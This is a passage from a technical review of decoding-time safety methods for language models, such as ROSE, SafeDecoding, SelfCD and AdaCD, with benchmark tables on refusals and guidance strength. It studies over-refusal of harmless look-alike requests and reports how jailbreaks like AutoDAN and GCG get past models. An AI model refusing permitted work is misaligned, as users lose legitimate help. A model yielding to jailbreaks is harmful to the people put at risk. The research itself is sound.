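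Their main baseline had no safety prompt, whereas ROSE includes one, but they also tested the Llama 2 safety prompt by itself. Zhong and colleagues use the same prompt in ROSE's normal run, and the input lengths are consistent with its use here. The difference between the second and third rows for each model should therefore be the effect of subtraction.

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and its column gives the percentage that the model refused. MT-Bench grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, here with Google's Gemma 3 as the judge.

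| Model | Method | HarmBench refusals | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No prompt | 67.5 | 55.6 | 8.18 |
| | Safety prompt | 90.0 | 52.1 | 7.84 |
| | ROSE | 82.5 | 52.4 | 7.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | No prompt | 98.5 | 23.7 | 6.96 |
| | Safety prompt | 100.0 | 22.0 | 5.88 |
| | ROSE | 99.0 | 22.3 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No prompt | 90.5 | 45.4 | 7.50 |
| | Safety prompt | 97.5 | 28.4 | 7.85 |
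| | ROSE | 83.0 | 28.5 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No prompt | 88.0 | 63.8 | 8.95 |
| | Safety prompt | 97.5 | 55.7 | 8.94 |
| | ROSE | 70.0 | 48.8 | 8.29 |

On all four models, the safety prompt alone produced more refusals of harmful requests than ROSE did. On both Llama 3.1 models, ROSE did worse than using no prompt. The sample was 200 requests, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance, but the fall from 97.5 to 70 percent on the largest model is too large to be explained by chance.

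Most of the loss of knowledge came from the safety prompt rather than from subtraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety prompt alone lowered the MMLU score from 45.4 to 28.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and subtraction did not change it further. Subtraction lowered the score by several more points only on the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 scored at the level of guessing throughout, so its score is uninformative.

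Mistral also refused fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest with ROSE (12 percent) than with the safety prompt (23 percent). With no prompt, it refused 9 percent. Since its refusals of harmful requests fell too, subtraction seems to have made it refuse less in general.

However, refusals are an imperfect measure of safety. Si and colleagues counted them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", "illegal" and "harmful". A reply that redirected the user to something safe without using any of these phrases would not count as a refusal, while a harmful answer with a legal warning would. Some of the extra non-refusals under ROSE may therefore be safe answers, but we can't tell how many from the counts.

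ROSE did better against some jailbreaks. AutoDAN, which automatically writes readable jailbreaks, got past Llama 3.1 8B 52.5 percent of the time with the safety prompt and 21.5 percent with ROSE. On Mistral, ROSE reduced the success rate from 61 to 25.5 percent. Against GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to a request, ROSE did worse than the safety prompt, with 14 percent of attacks succeeding on Llama 3.1 8B instead of 5.5 percent.

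### When the model refuses the bad prompt too

Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are particularly hard to get from Llama 3. If so, the negative run may contain a refusal, and subtracting it would push the model away from refusing. The example below reuses the request for a threatening letter, with invented numbers for a model that becomes more cautious when its system prompt tells it to ignore the law.

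| First token | Safety prompt | Negative prompt | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Dear | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model would have refused, but subtraction makes it write the letter. By the same arithmetic as before, this reversal happens at α = 0.5 only if the odds of refusing under the negative prompt exceed the square of the odds under the safety prompt. Here the odds are 9 to 1 under the negative prompt and 1.5 to 1 under the safety prompt, and 1.5 squared is 2.25. If the odds were 1.5 to 1 under both prompts, the model would still refuse after subtraction.

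This would explain several of the results. Alpaca rarely refused under the reverse prompt on DangerousQA, so subtraction improved its safety. Llama 3.1 readily refuses direct requests, and subtraction reduced its refusals. ROSE did help Llama 3.1 under an AutoDAN jailbreak, where the model often complies and the negative run is therefore more likely to contain a harmful answer to subtract. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that ROSE improved Llama 2 chat's answers when they put a jailbreak before each request.

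ROSE's reverse prompt also tells the model to feel free to share false information, which refusal training does less to prevent than harmful answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ROSE beat the safety prompt on all four models Si and colleagues tested. On Llama 3.1 70B, for example, ROSE scored 53.1 percent and the safety prompt 43.3 percent.

The lost refusals may have other explanations. For example, without a plausibility cutoff, subtraction can favour an odd first token, and the answer may then continue without any of the phrases that count as a refusal. The direct test would be to give each model only the negative prompt, make the same harmful requests and count its refusals. Zhong and colleagues published such a test for Alpaca, which still gave safe responses to 47 to 63 percent of XSTest's unsafe requests under the reverse prompt. Zhao and colleagues did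 something similar for their two uncensored models. Si and colleagues stated a suspicion about Llama 3 but did not measure it.

A developer can avoid the problem by making sure that the negative run complies. Hu and colleagues' CARE does this with an uncensored copy of the model, which requires keeping a second model in memory. An adversarial prompt like Zhao and colleagues' might achieve the same with less memory, since its training directly penalises refusal. Other researchers deliberately subtract refusal to make an overcautious model more willing to answer.

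## Paired tests on harmful and harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The original experiments with ROSE and with learned prompts did not rule out such indiscriminate refusal. Paired tests detect it by also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The refusal rate on harmless requests can also expose a faulty measurement. Si and colleagues tested SAGE, a prompt that tells a model to judge the safety of a request before answering it. With SAGE, Mistral 7B's measured refusal rate rose from 67.5 to 100 percent on HarmBench's harmful requests and from 9 to 100 percent on XSTest's harmless ones. The model was probably still answering requests, because its MT-Bench score rose from 8.2 to 9.1. Si and colleagues counted certain phrases as refusals, and a written safety judgment is likely to contain some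 of them, so the HarmBench figure may be inflated too.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Almost any model will answer a request for a cake recipe, so researchers test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" (about stopping a computer program) with questions about killing a person. OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection of harmless look-alikes. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third set, OKTest. The researchers had GPT-4 write harmless questions using words from a list of more than a thousand sensitive words, then checked the questions by hand and kept 300 for the test.

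Shi and colleagues also studied why models refuse such questions. They had Llama 2 and Vicuna classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe, and estimated how much particular words influenced the classification. A word such as "kill" had about as much influence in a harmless question as in a harmful one. A safety prompt increased that influence, which may be why safety prompts tend to raise refusal rates on both harmful and harmless questions.

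### Adding refusal and subtracting it

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, push every answer towards refusal. They collected a model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and trained a copy of the model on them to make a safety expert. For the first two tokens of an answer, the program scores each candidate by combining the two models' probabilities:

base + 3 × (expert − base)

This equals 3 × expert − 2 × base, so the original model serves as the anti-expert. The program considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and the original model continues alone after two tokens. Xu, Jiang and colleagues kept the intervention short partly because applying it to every token could make the model too cautious.

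On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 100 to 4 percent, and that of AutoDAN attacks from 88 to 0 percent. The model's MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics, so a steady score is weak evidence about how the model handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Shi and colleagues' method, SelfCD, pushes every answer away from refusal. It runs the model with and without a safety prompt and treats the difference as the model's tendency to refuse. At the recommended strength, the rule is:

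prompted − 2.5 × (prompted − unprompted)

This equals 2.5 × unprompted − 1.5 × prompted, which is anti-only subtraction at α = 1.5 with the *safety* prompt as the negative prompt, so SelfCD subtracts caution rather than harm.

Across eight models, the average refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests was 37.2 percent with the safety prompt and 4.8 percent with SelfCD. Removing the safety prompt lowered the rate to 20.5 percent, so about half of the improvement required no subtraction. On OKTest, about two-thirds of the improvement came from removing the prompt.

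To check that the models were still safe with SelfCD, Shi and colleagues compared four models' answers to harmful requests with and without it. The two versions did almost equally well, but the comparison did not measure how many harmful requests each one refused.

### How AdaCD chooses a direction

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD), which lets the direction change from token to token. AdaCD also runs the model twice. The plain run contains only the user's request, and the refusing run adds the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" AdaCD divides each token's probability in the refusing run by its probability in the plain run, then rescales the ratios to add up to one. The result is the refusal distribution, which is highest for the tokens whose probability the prompt raises by the largest factor.

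The program starts from the refusing run's probabilities and either adds or subtracts 4.5 times the refusal distribution. It adds only if two conditions hold:

- **Agreement.** Both runs have the same top token. (The formal rule is that 1 divided by the token's rank in the plain run must be at least 0.9, which only the first rank satisfies.)
- **Confidence.** The top probability in the plain run is at least 0.9 times the top probability in the refusing run.

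If either condition fails, the program subtracts. It repeats this for the first 10 tokens, and then the model continues normally. A plausibility cutoff removes every token less than a hundredth as likely as the plain run's top token.

The table works through the first token of an answer to "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. The probabilities for the two runs are invented.

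| First token | Plain run | Refusing run | Refusal distribution | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (as in "I can't") | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.868 | −2.94 |
| Killing | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.018 | −0.07 |
| To | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.108 | −0.47 |
| junk | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | −0.02 |

Both runs give "I" the highest probability, but the plain run's 0.60 is less than 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.87, so the confidence condition fails and the program subtracts. The junk token then has the highest score, but the cutoff removes it and the answer begins with "Killing". If the question were about a real murder, the plain run might give "I" a probability of 0.98. Both conditions would then hold, and the program would add the refusal distribution instead.

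For this question, Qi and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B gave "I" a probability of 61 percent and "Kill" less than 1 percent. Subtraction raised "Kill" to 90 percent. The usual cutoff of a tenth would have removed "Kill", so the team chose a hundredth.

Removing the cutoff garbled the text. One model answered a question about killing time at the airport with "Airort delays K". Without the cutoff, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 16.6 to 57.9 percent on harmless requests and fell from 99.1 to 86.3 percent on harmful ones. Qi and colleagues warn that such rates are unreliable when the text is garbled.

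### Results on three models

Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD on three chat models. They averaged refusal rates for harmless requests over XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest, and for harmful requests over XSTest's harmful half and two other collections. They used Wildguard, a model trained to classify answers, to identify refusals.

They also ran SelfCD, SSD (which relies on a small safety-trained model) and a method that removes a refusal signal from the model's activations. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the percentage of harmful requests refused.

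| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.6 / 99.3 | 41.2 / 99.7 | 14.8 / 99.4 |
| SSD | 72.0 / 99.9 | 40.9 / 99.9 | 16.2 / 99.8 |
| SelfCD | 19.9 / 91.5 | 36.4 / 94.5 | 8.7 / 93.4 |
| Activation editing | 21.8 / 96.3 | 34.9 / 97.2 | 10.8 / 98.0 |
| AdaCD, always adding | 56.6 / 99.6 | 56.2 / 99.9 | 31.3 / 100.0 |
| AdaCD, always subtracting | 10.0 / 95.4 | 28.1 / 98.4 | 6.4 / 98.7 |
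| AdaCD, switching | 16.6 / 99.1 | 33.0 / 99.9 | 7.9 / 99.7 |

SelfCD's fixed subtraction made Llama 3 more willing to answer harmless questions, but the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.7 to 8.5 percent. Shi and colleagues had not found a drawback of that size when they compared answers. SelfCD also lowered the average helpfulness score on ordinary requests from 4.75 to 3.63 out of 5, while AdaCD left it at 4.78. SelfCD has no plausibility cutoff, so broken text may account for some of its poor results.

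The two fixed versions of AdaCD give the fairest test of switching, because they share the full method's prompt, strength and cutoff. Always adding refusal made the models refuse many more harmless requests, and always subtracting it made them answer more of the harmful ones. But for all three models, always subtracting still led to fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer answers to harmful ones than SelfCD did, so much of AdaCD's advantage over SelfCD must come from its other features, such as the blunter prompt and the cutoff.

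On Llama 3, AdaCD's switching refused 3.7 points more of the harmful requests than constant subtraction did, but also 6.6 points more of the harmless ones. Switching still does more than weaken the subtraction. A program that applied constant subtraction to a random 71 percent of requests would refuse the same 16.6 percent of harmless requests as AdaCD, but only about 96.5 percent of harmful ones, compared with AdaCD's 99.1 percent. AdaCD also beats the equivalent random mixture on the other two models, but by only about one point.

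A constant direction therefore reduces one error while increasing the other, and a rule that uses the context can strike a better balance. AdaCD adds only 2 to 5 percent to the time per token because it needs the second run for only 10 tokens. SelfCD roughly doubled the time.

### What the switch detects

Most of AdaCD's benefit on OR-Bench comes from the confidence condition. The table shows the percentage of OR-Bench's harmless requests that each model refused.

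| Model | Alone | AdaCD without the confidence condition | Full AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.2 | 65.0 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.7 | 78.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.6 | 28.8 | 16.7 |

This is probably because models refuse harmless look-alikes less confidently than they refuse harmful requests. AdaCD in effect uses that confidence to detect harm, in place of the harm prior used in exact removal. The model learned to recognise harm in its earlier safety training, and subtraction removes only low-confidence refusals.

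The detector should fail whenever the model fails to recognise harm. If a jailbreak makes the plain run favour "Sure" while the refusing run favours "I", the agreement condition is not met. AdaCD then subtracts refusal, which makes a harmful answer more likely. Qi and colleagues' results do not show whether this happens, because their models already refused nearly 99 percent or more of the requests in every harmful set.

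Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) interpret disagreement between models in the opposite way in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD). They use a small model trained to refuse even if an attacker has supplied the first words of a harmful answer. They first combined it with a large model at a fixed strength, as in SafeDecoding, but no strength preserved both safety and skill at mathematics. In their final method, the small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the program checks them against the combined predictions of both models. If the program accepts most of these tokens, it treats the request as harmless and relies mainly on the large model, but if it rejects many, it treats the request as dangerous and also allows tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

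Wang and colleagues found that the acceptance rate clearly separated mathematics problems from harmful requests. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. If the small model refuses the question about a Python process while the large model answers it, SSD will treat the disagreement as a sign of harm. That would explain why SSD more than doubled Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests. It had little effect on the other two models, but Qi and colleagues had to train the small models for those themselves. They also did not test the attack that SSD was built to resist, so their table does not measure its main benefit.

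The detector is a separate component in a method for models that take pictures as input. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a benchmark that pairs each question with one picture that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous. For example, a request for help practising a swing is usually harmless but is dangerous in a crowded office. They first subtracted the model's predictions for a noisy copy of the picture, which favours tokens that depend on what the picture shows.

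In ordinary chat, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 94.2 to 97.8 percent with safe pictures and from 7.3 to 9.5 percent with dangerous ones. On a separate set of harmless requests, refusals fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent. Because the model still mishandled about nine in ten of the dangerous chat cases, the full method uses another model to classify the request as safe or unsafe given the picture. It then raises or lowers the logits of refusal words based on the result, though neither step subtracts a model of harm.

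### Dialects and identity groups

Before chat models learned to refuse requests, over-suppression mostly meant that a model could no longer write or continue certain text well. Two studies from 2021 measured this effect for minority groups. Neither tested subtracting an anti-expert, but one tested GeDi, a closely related method that the DExperts tests used for comparison.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: GeDi; further training on non-toxic comments; PPLM, which steers the model's activations with a toxicity classifier; and generating 10 texts and keeping the least toxic. They then measured how well the detoxified models predicted non-toxic tweets written by people. Some tweets were in African-American English, and others were equivalents in what the researchers call White-Aligned English.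 A third group mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on the White-Aligned tweets and more than quadrupled it on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As GeDi's strength increased, that ratio rose to almost 400. Crowd workers who judged generated text found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African-American English prompts than of White-Aligned ones, and strayed from the topic more often.

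Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied three methods: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering finished outputs, and PPLM. They measured lost coverage mainly on the models with filtered training data. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but filtering the training data worsened predictions more for text about female actors. It also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-Aligned English.

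Perspective's bias against identity words also distorted the toxicity scores. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as very likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove mostly harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also proved that such a loss can occur with little change in average fluency. A filter that accepts at least a share ε of finished outputs can raise the model's average loss (the log of perplexity) on a text of n tokens by at most −log(ε) / n. For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts one text in ten, the limit is 0.023, or a 2.3 percent rise in perplexity. A filter could therefore reject every text about women and raise perplexity only slightly.

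Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the bias to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear often in text labelled toxic. They trained on the same collection of Jigsaw comments as DExperts, so DExperts probably has the same problem.

A matched expert would not remove the penalty on harmless dialect words, because matching cancels only what the toxic and non-toxic comments have in common. If such a word is three times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, then with α = 2, as in DExperts, the rule divides its probability by nine before rescaling.

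## What happens when guidance strength is varied

Researchers chose the guidance strength, α, for each of these results, usually after trying several values. Some also published results for the other values, which give a dose-response curve showing how far harm falls as α rises and where fluency or accuracy starts to drop. A curve from one model and one set of prompts can show whether the output changes smoothly, but not whether the same α suits every prompt or would work on another model or another harm.

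### Smooth curves in DExperts

In their sentiment test, Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. A negative α swaps the expert and the anti-expert, which makes the text more negative. Sentiment and perplexity changed gradually with α. They chose 3.2 because the curve flattens around there, so further loss of fluency brings a smaller gain in positivity.

Their toxicity curve is also smooth, but it only covers guidance strengths from 1.0 to 2.2, and they chose 2.0. It therefore can't show where toxicity stops falling, or whether the text becomes incoherent at 3 or 4.

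### A noisier curve on a newer model

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) varied α in the kind of paired prompt steering that Trache, a co-author, tested on Llama 3.1 8B. As in the thesis, it measured the distance in Perspective scores from an answer the user had liked, so a positive reduction is an improvement.

| α | Reduction in distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −24.8% | 2.69 |
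| 0.50 | −19.5% | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | −22.1% | 2.74 |
| 1.00 | −4.1% | 2.74 |
| 1.50 | 4.2% | 2.78 |
| 2.00 | 8.6% | 2.83 |
| 2.20 | 2.1% | 2.87 |

The 25 percent deterioration at α = 0.25 is probably mostly noise, because steering that weak should barely change the text. The table is therefore poor evidence that weak steering is worse than none, or that the usable range starts somewhere above 1. The sweep used a single random seed. On three other seeds, α = 2.2 reduced the distance by an average of 28.9 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the sweep, and Trache's thesis reported 12.7 percent for paired steering at the same strength. The results vary too much for the table to show which α is best, but it does suggest that perplexity rises only slowly up to 2.2.

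A second method in the same paper, which lowers the logit of each candidate token according to a toxicity classifier's score, has a much clearer limit. Raising its strength from 10,000 to 30,000 slightly reduced the benefit, from 33.6 to 30.9 percent, and increased perplexity from 2.6 to 11.7. Most of that increase had occurred by 15,000, where perplexity was 7.5.

### Where accuracy starts to fall

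Code is a useful test of collapse because a program either passes its tests or fails. Sanchez and colleagues gave code-writing models 164 Python tasks and subtracted the predictions the models made without the task description. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 100 attempts. In the usual notation, α is γ − 1.

| γ | 350M model, 1 attempt | 2B model, 1 attempt | 350M model, 100 attempts | 2B model, 100 attempts |
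|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no subtraction) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 20.9 | 18.3 | 29.2 |
| 1.75 | 10.3 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 28.6 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 24.4 |

(The paper prints identical figures for its 2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models, probably by mistake, so the 2B columns may belong to either.)

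With one attempt per task, a little guidance helped slightly, and γ = 2 hurt both models. With 100 attempts, every guidance strength did worse than no guidance. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it. Guidance had removed correct answers that were unlikely, and a test with one answer per prompt would not detect this loss.

But in the same paper's chatbot test, human voters liked γ = 3 best. Each strength got only about 100 votes, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the chatbot clearly still worked at a strength well above the one that damaged the code. A few odd word choices will usually break a Python program, while a chatbot's answer can still sound sad or enthusiastic with them.

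In two later sweeps, the useful range was also fairly low. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) scored answers with a reward model and compared them in pairs. Quality held up for α between 0 and 0.5 and then dropped sharply, and answers from the lower range consistently beat answers from 0.6 to 1.0.

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) strengthens a system prompt by subtracting the model's predictions under "You are a helpful assistant". When the prompt asked for a persona that lacked some ability, one accuracy measure fell from 83.5 percent at guidance strength α = 0 to 65.5 percent at α = 2, which the paper treats as an unwanted loss of general ability. It recommends starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

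The same paper also covers chatbots that should answer only questions within their role. A higher α made them reject more of the questions they were supposed to answer. Subtracting an explicit bad prompt describing an assistant that "answers every question regardless of your role" worked better. With it, some models both accepted more of the proper questions and refused more of the others. A well-chosen negative prompt can therefore widen the usable range of α, at least where the unwanted behaviour is this easy to describe.

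### The limit built into ROSE's formula

Zhong and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 1.1 on Alpaca-7B, using the multiple-choice test CValues. The score rose steadily up to 0.7 but had dropped at 1.1. They attribute the drop to the logits of normal tokens being seriously disturbed.

ROSE subtracts α times the negative run's logits from the safe run's logits. If the two runs agree on every logit, the result is (1 − α) times those logits. At α = 0.9 the tokens keep their original order, at 1 they all tie, and at 1.1 the order reverses, so the least likely token scores highest. The guidance strength therefore has a ceiling of 1 in this formula, whatever the model or the harm. The collapse of CARE's answers near α = 1 is consistent with this limit.

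The ceiling on α also means that equal steps in α are not equal steps in guidance strength. An α of 0.7 corresponds to a strength of about 2.3 in the usual anti-only formula, and an α of 0.9 corresponds to 9. A curve that changes gently up to 0.7 and then sharply may reflect only this uneven scale.

Multiple choice also tolerates small distortions, because the model only has to pick one option and no later text depends on that choice. Zhong and colleagues used a lower strength, 0.5, for written answers. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) compared the two formats in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, subtracting the predictions of a weaker version of the model. Multiple-choice accuracy improved over a wide range of strengths and peaked near 0.5. Written answers needed a strength of 0.2 to 0.3, and their accuracy fell steeply above that because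 early changes compound as the text grows.

### What perplexity misses

Several of these curves use perplexity to detect collapse, but repetitive text also gets a low perplexity. Guidance can encourage repetition by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowered the average entropy of next-token predictions, which measures how spread out they are, from 5.4 to 4.7.

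*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* replicated DExperts on GPT-2 Small, starting at α = 2. The text was repetitive, so the replication lowered α to 1.5 and added a separate penalty for repeated words. DExperts had shown no such loss of variety on GPT-2 Large at α = 2.

Guidance can also remove content while leaving the text fluent. In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues used their sentiment experts to rewrite a restaurant review, "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" At α = 2 it became "A very nice restaurant". That sentence would have acceptable perplexity, but the complaint is gone. Sanchez and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic problems. At high γ, the models still ended their reasoning with an answer in the right format, but more of the answers were wrong.

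Judges can detect some of this. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steered a model's activations to reduce toxicity and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the fluency of 250 outputs. Under constant steering, nearly all of GPT-2's outputs were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, while Gemma's fluency stayed fairly stable. But activation steering is a different kind of intervention, and the human votes in Sanchez and colleagues' sweep concerned harmless instructions, so neither study measured how readers would rate text at different strengths of harm subtraction.

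### Why 2.0, 3.2 and 4.5 are not comparable

The chosen strengths look like points on one scale. They multiply different things.

| Method and task | Chosen strength | What it multiplies | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, toxicity | 2.0 | Expert logits − anti-expert logits | Base model's 90% nucleus |
| DExperts, sentiment | 3.2 | The same, with movie-review models | Base model's 90% nucleus |
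| ROSE, written answers | 0.5 | Logits under the reverse prompt | All |
| AdaCD, refusals | 4.5 | Probabilities in the refusal distribution | At least 1% of the top token's probability |
| Classifier guidance, toxicity | 10,000 | Toxicity scores weighted by the user's sensitivity | A fixed number of top candidates |

Even the two DExperts values are hard to compare. The steering applied is α times the difference between the two experts' logits, and that difference depends on their training. If more training doubled every difference, α = 1 would have the same effect as α = 2 did before. Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity models for one pass over a large set of comments and the sentiment models for three passes over a few thousand reviews. So an α of 3.2 for sentiment doesn't mean that controlling sentiment took 60 percent more steering than reducing toxicity.

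AdaCD's 4.5 differs more, because it multiplies probabilities. No token can start with a probability above 1, so subtracting 4.5 times the refusal distribution gives a negative score to any token whose probability in that distribution is above 0.22. In the invented example about Call of Duty, the first token switches from "I" to "Killing" once α passes about 1.1, and all values from 3.5 to 5, the range Qi and colleagues tested, would produce the same first token.

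The cutoff also changes the effective strength. When Qi and colleagues kept the strength α fixed but raised the cutoff from a hundredth to a tenth of the top probability, refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.6 to 19.3 percent for Llama 3 and from 33.0 to 37.0 percent for Gemma 2. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. The notation can be confusing because *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses α for the cutoff rather than the strength.

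### One strength for every request

A smooth average can hide opposite effects on different prompts. When Qi and colleagues raised α from 3.5 to 5.0 on Llama 3, refusals of harmless requests fell steadily, while refusals of harmful requests rose and then fell. They attribute the later fall to more neutral answers when α is too high. They chose 4.5 as the best balance and suggest varying α by request in future work.

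The AdaCD paper also varied the threshold that decides whether the method adds or subtracts refusal. A lower threshold makes adding more common. The paper tested 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 and found the best balance at 0.9. With this threshold, the method has two settings to tune, not counting the cutoff.

Safety and usefulness conflict more sharply in SafeDecoding, which pushes answers towards refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) tested different fixed values of α, the guidance strength, and measured attack success, mathematical skill, and performance on harmless requests. No single value gave both high safety and high usefulness. At high α, attacks failed more often but usefulness fell almost linearly. At low α, safety worsened for very little extra usefulness, so only a narrow middle range of values was workable. Wang and colleagues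 also found no fixed strength that preserved both safety and mathematical skill.

*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) subtracts predictions for a noisy copy of the input image. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, raising the guidance strength α made the model less accurate at telling safe situations from dangerous ones and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The final setting was 0.3.

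Varying the strength by token can help. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* applies full strength only where the model's top two tokens are close, and reduces it where one is clearly ahead. With this rule, accuracy improved at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, a range in which a fixed strength overshot. But if a jailbreak has made the model confident in a dangerous answer, the rule would leave that answer alone.

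### Steering only the first few tokens

Another way to limit the subtraction is to apply it to fewer tokens. Qi and colleagues varied the number of opening tokens that AdaCD steers. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Tokens steered | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 / 99.3 | 41.2 / 99.7 | 14.8 / 99.4 |
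| 5 | 16.5 / 97.8 | 35.8 / 99.9 | 8.6 / 99.3 |
| 10 | 16.6 / 99.1 | 33.0 / 99.9 | 7.9 / 99.7 |
| 40 | 16.6 / 99.2 | 32.8 / 99.9 | 7.4 / 99.9 |
| All (up to 512) | 16.3 / 99.4 | 32.4 / 99.9 | 6.9 / 99.9 |

Steering only the first ten tokens achieved at least 87 percent of the full reduction in over-refusal on every model. The short intervention may also explain why AdaCD can use such a large α, because the model soon returns to writing normally and errors have little time to compound. Qi and colleagues counted only refusals in this test and did not measure whether steering all 512 tokens made the answers worse.

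The result probably applies less well to toxicity in ordinary prose, because a story can turn violent in its tenth sentence, long after the steering has stopped. DExperts' 20-token texts are too short to test this.

### Moving a tuned strength to another model

AdaCD provides the best evidence that a guidance strength can carry over from one model to another. Qi and colleagues published their α sweep for Llama 3 only, but α = 4.5 also reduced over-refusal on Gemma 2 and Qwen3 without reducing refusals of harmful requests, though it may not be the best value for those models. Limiting the intervention to ten tokens and applying a cutoff probably made the exact value less important.

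DExperts transferred less well. Although the replication used Liu and colleagues' published expert and anti-expert, it ran them on GPT-2 Small instead of GPT-2 Large and had to lower α from 2.0 because of repetition. It doesn't measure that repetition, so this is weak evidence, though the models are from the same family and the harm is of the same kind.

Activation steering has a similar problem. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) found that the best strengths for code, mathematics and medicine differed in scale because the models' activations did. Replacing the automatically calibrated intervention threshold with a fixed one of 0.2 cut the rate of insecure code to 10 percent, but the model then solved only 5 percent of ordinary programming problems, a failure that tuning for security alone would have missed.

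It is harder to judge from these sweeps whether an α tuned for one harm would work for another, because none of them tunes α separately for several harms while keeping the model and formula fixed. Koulischer and colleagues' antibody experiment made this comparison for unwanted sequence families, and a strength tuned on a common family was far too high for a rare one.

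## Tests on harms the subtracted component was not built from

Subtracting an anti-expert lowers a token's probability relative to the alternatives only if the anti-expert favours that token more than the base model does. The anti-expert can therefore penalise only what it has learned to predict, however strong the guidance is.

Subtraction can even make harms the anti-expert was not trained on slightly more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model continues a sentence about immigrants with a slur 10 percent of the time, a politely worded stereotype 10 percent of the time and something harmless 80 percent of the time. For an anti-expert trained on abusive comments, the figures are 55, 5 and 40 percent. Both models make the stereotype one-eighth as likely as the harmless text, so anti-only subtraction at α = 2 keeps that ratio while nearly eliminating the slur. The two other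 continuations share the freed probability, and the stereotype rises from 10 to 11 percent.

How well an anti-expert transfers probably depends on what is new about the harm. If only the target group changes, much of the insulting language stays the same. Implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs or threats, shares fewer words with ordinary abuse. In a new language, almost all the words change. An AI agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless alone, such as copying a customer list and then emailing it to a stranger.

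### New target groups

The best-controlled evidence comes from a comparison in *UniDetox*, which trained anti-experts on 25,150 hateful statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Four models then continued statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that expresses prejudice mostly without slurs. Some of the statements were about the kinds of groups in the training data, and others were about people with physical or mental disabilities, a category excluded from that data.

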